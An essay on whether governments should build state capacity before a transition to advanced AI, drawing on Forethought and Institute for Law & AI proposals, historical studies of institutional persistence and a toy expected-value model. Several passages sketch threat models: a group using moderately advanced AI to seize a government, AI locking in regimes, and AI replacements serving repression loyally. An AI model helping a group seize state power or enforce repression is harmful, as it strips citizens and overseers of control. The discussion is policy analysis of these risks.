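Even if AI will soon be excellent at designing institutions, a government may have reason not to wait for it. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that improving slow-moving institutions may be possible only before such AI arrives. They accept that waiting makes sense for some other tasks. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, for example, most of what researchers achieve by searching for drugs manually will matter only until that AI arrives.

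"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people continue to think and negotiate at their usual speed. Its example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days in 1962 and would have lasted about 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course.

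MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why institutional work can't all wait. Some dangers will come before the AI that could deal with them. For example, a group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a government, and would then also control the better AI that came later. Treaties take years to negotiate. Officials and company heads usually hold their posts for years, so whoever is in office when the transition begins will make many of the decisions.

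Agreement is also easier before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once one has won, it has no reason to share. Within a country, almost everyone might likewise now support rules that stop any small group from taking over the state. Strengthening the courts and legislatures that would enforce those rules may become much harder once it is clear who would lose power.

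Governments also need to prepare to use better AI when it arrives. British and American civil servants who work on sensitive subjects can't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Changing the rules on procurement and confidentiality, and training staff, could help governments get useful advice from AI months earlier, which might matter a great deal during a very fast transition.

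These arguments support investing in capacity even under a full reset, because they concern how a country handles the transition. They apply best to checks on power, treaties and AI expertise in the countries that build advanced AI, and are less relevant to whether Ghana should reform its civil service exams. For most countries, the case for acting early is based on simpler needs, such as a way to pay people who have lost their jobs.

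### Keeping options open

Governments don't yet know which rules advanced AI will need. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but start building the ability to regulate well later. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to test models and share information take years, so a government that waits until the dangers are obvious will probably be too late.

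Waiting to choose a rule until a competent regulator is in place is valuable only if the regulator learns something useful in time and still has the power to act on it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one of two rules is right and nobody yet knows which. Choosing the right one brings a gain of 10, and choosing the wrong one brings a loss of 10. A government that picks at random now has an expected gain of zero. One that first builds the regulator and then chooses correctly 90% of the time has an expected gain of 8. If there is a 30% chance that the transition comes before the regulator is ready, the expected gain falls to 5.6.

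Most of what Winter and Bullock propose is inexpensive. They want safety reporting from AI companies to governments, legal protection for employees who reveal serious dangers, more government testing of models, and a reserve of private-sector experts who could help in an emergency. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. Watney estimates that the American government's AI testing centre would need about $84 million a year to carry out the Trump administration's AI plan.

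They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. A few months later DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another to cover models like DeepSeek's, while an agency could have changed the threshold much faster.

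Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, and that so much is at stake that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable. This goes too far, because a project with a 5% chance of helping might also have a 3% chance of doing equal harm, which would remove more than half of its expected benefit. Skilled staff and political attention are also scarce even in rich countries, and a poor country that spends heavily on AI preparation may have to spend less on vaccines. The argument is much stronger for an $84 million testing centre than for unlimited spending.

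Preparation also has to last until it is needed. Watney warns that if only one party supports an AI institution, the next government may dismantle much of it. If the five-year project in the main example has a 10% chance of being closed by a new government in each year after it matures, the expected value of a better-handled transition, and of anything carried over, falls by about half. Support from several parties could therefore be worth as much as doubling those benefits.

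Crises can speed up the building of state capacity. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States created a space agency, a defence research agency and a large education programme within about a year. Watney expects similar moments in AI policy, perhaps after a major cyberattack, and wants people to draft laws and recruit experts beforehand. A prepared plan can considerably shorten the wait for narrow capacity, but a country would still need to train its judges.

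### What survived earlier upheavals

The carry-over share is the hardest number to estimate, because no country has been through a transition to transformative AI. The industrial revolution suggests it need not be zero. Britain's Parliament, the Catholic Church and many states predate factories and still exist. Campaigners against slavery began while most people still farmed, and their achievements lasted into the industrial age. AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did could therefore leave much of the earlier world in place. If AI changes the world much more than that, the comparison is a weaker guide.

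Advanced AI could also make some arrangements unusually durable. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that constitutions and scriptures help institutions survive because people can copy them exactly, and that AI might store an entire regime's values in the same way. It might also enforce treaties indefinitely, even after both sides regret them. With such lock-in, the carry-over share would vary widely between institutions. A constitution or division of property in force when lock-in happened could last for centuries, while the tax office that existed alongside it disappeared.

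Two studies of earlier upheavals found that the effects of a state's administration lasted after the state itself was gone. The Habsburg Empire governed much of central and eastern Europe and had a reputation for fairly honest officials. It collapsed after the First World War, and its former border now runs through Poland, Ukraine, Romania, Serbia and Montenegro. *The Habsburg Empire and the long half-life of economic institutions* (Becker and Woessmann, 2013) summarises research that compared people in these five countries who lived within 200 kilometres of each other on opposite sides of the old border.

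In a 2006 survey, people on the Habsburg side of the old border trusted courts and police more and were less likely to bribe them. Firms on that side also trusted the courts more. These differences disappeared when the researchers tested hypothetical borders 100 kilometres to either side, so they did not simply reflect a gradual change from west to east. The two sides had also had similar medieval towns and trade routes. *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!*, the full paper by Becker, Boeckh and colleagues, supports the result with a method that accounts for people's location in two dimensions.

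But the effect was narrow. People on the Habsburg side did not trust each other more, and there was no significant difference in trust in the president or parliament. The researchers think the legacy came from everyday dealings with local officials, but they don't know exactly how it survived. Many families moved or fled during the twentieth century, so parents teaching their children is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Schools and local communities may also have helped.

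Dell, Lane and Querubin (2018), in *The Historical State, Local Collective Action, and Economic Development in Vietnam*, also found an economic legacy. Dai Viet, a centralised state in what is now northern Vietnam, gradually expanded south into land that had belonged to the Khmer (Cambodian) empire. It organised one area into administrative villages in 1698 but did not organise the adjacent area to the west until the early nineteenth century, shortly before France colonised the region. In these villages, elected councils divided the tax bill, kept records and supervised public works. Under the Khmer system, peasants instead paid tribute to landowners who protected them.

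France abolished both systems, and the two areas have since had the same central governments, first French, then South Vietnamese, then communist. Yet households on the side with the longer history of village government now consume about a third more. Between 1969 and 1973, people there were nearly twice as likely to take part in local civic organisations. Their villages were more likely to collect taxes and had better access to schools and basic health care.

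In 1967 South Vietnam gave villages larger budgets and elected leaders, and Dell and colleagues think this reform worked best where villagers had governed themselves before. If so, old habits of cooperation became useful again once a new state gave villagers a way to use them. But the legacy was local, as in the Habsburg case. These areas did not get better services from the provincial government, and their people viewed the national government more negatively.

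Neither study measures how much of the original advantage carried over, because that would require knowing how large the advantage was, and nobody surveyed Dai Viet households in 1850. Researchers may also be more likely to study borders where they expect a legacy, which would make persistence look more common than it is.

Roman Britain is a counterexample to persistence. It had a tax system, a professional army, towns and a money economy. Roman rule ended around 410, and within a few decades most towns were nearly empty and people had largely stopped using coins. Nobody minted coins there again until the seventh century. But in Gaul, Frankish kings took over parts of the Roman administration and were still updating tax registers in the late sixth century.

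The difference probably depended more on who came afterwards than on how capable each administration had been. The Franks had a use for Roman tax registers, and Gaul still had bishops and landowners who knew how to administer it. In Britain the army's pay stopped, and no successor kept the system going. After a transition to AI, a country's land records might similarly survive because an AI administration needed them, while its skilled auditors would have no work left.

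These cases suggest that the carry-over share is above zero for local habits and useful records, and possibly near zero for formal organisations. But in Eastern Europe and Vietnam, people kept the habits alive by dealing with each other. If AI systems handle most contact between citizens and the state, a tradition of refusing bribes may matter little. An expectation of fair treatment could still matter, because people who have it are more likely to challenge a bad decision.

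### When persistence makes things worse

Harmful legacies can last too. The Habsburgs also ran the Military Frontier, a defensive zone along their border with the Ottoman Empire. *History matters*, a study of the Croatian part, found that former frontier areas are poorer today. People there trust each other less and trust the authorities more, but also bribe officials more often. Much of the fighting in Croatia in the 1990s took place in these areas, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the Habsburgs.

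The possibility of misuse changes the value of building capacity. Suppose there is a chance q that a government uses its new capacity against its people during and after the transition, doing as much harm as good use would have done good. The expected value is then:

benefits before the transition + (1 − 2q) × (better-handled transition + advantage carried over)

For the five-year project, the expected benefits before the transition are 5.7. Under a full reset, the part in the second bracket is 7, and the project breaks even when q is about 0.91. With a carry-over share of one half, that part rises to 24.5 and the break-even q falls to about 0.62. Persistence enlarges both the possible harm and the possible benefit, so more of it raises the project's value when q is below one half and lowers it when q is above one half. At a q of 0.75, for example, the project is worth 2.2 under a full reset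 but −6.6 with a share of one half.

This calculation is generous, partly because it assumes that capacity does only good before the transition. Georgia's reformed police were breaking up protests within three years. If misuse also reversed those early benefits, the project would break even at a q of 0.5, whatever the carry-over share.

It also assumes that good and bad uses are equally likely to last. Rulers have always had to worry that their soldiers and officials might change sides, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI replacements could be much more reliably loyal. Suppose all the capacity used for repression carries over, but only half the capacity used well does. The five-year project then breaks even when q is about 0.45, so it could be a bad investment even if misuse were less likely than good use.

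No single value of q fits every country or every kind of capacity. Denmark's benefits office is much less likely to serve repression than a police database in an autocracy. Winter and Bullock rely on this difference to answer the worry that governments will abuse new powers. They favour capacities, such as testing AI models for dangers, that help protect citizens without making the government equally able to threaten them. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, although a fast-moving disaster might call for them. They also suggest the law should let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

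Charlie Bullock (2026) concedes in a shorter article that nobody can promise governments won't abuse new powers. A government determined to repress its people could also repeal the law on AI systems or make repression legal. The proposal is most useful in countries where courts and legislatures still restrain the government, which are also the countries where q is lowest.

*How to Make the Future Better* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless legislators renew them. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with a temporary agreement, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. They started negotiating a permanent agreement after five years, and it came into force four years later.

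In the example's terms, an expiry date lowers the carry-over share of good and bad arrangements alike. That tradeoff is sensible when nobody knows whether an arrangement will turn out good or bad, as with legal rights for AI systems. It makes less sense for a court or an audit office, because a ruler who wanted to get rid of it could let it expire. An expiry date on surveillance powers protects people only if the government that holds them can't renew them on its own.
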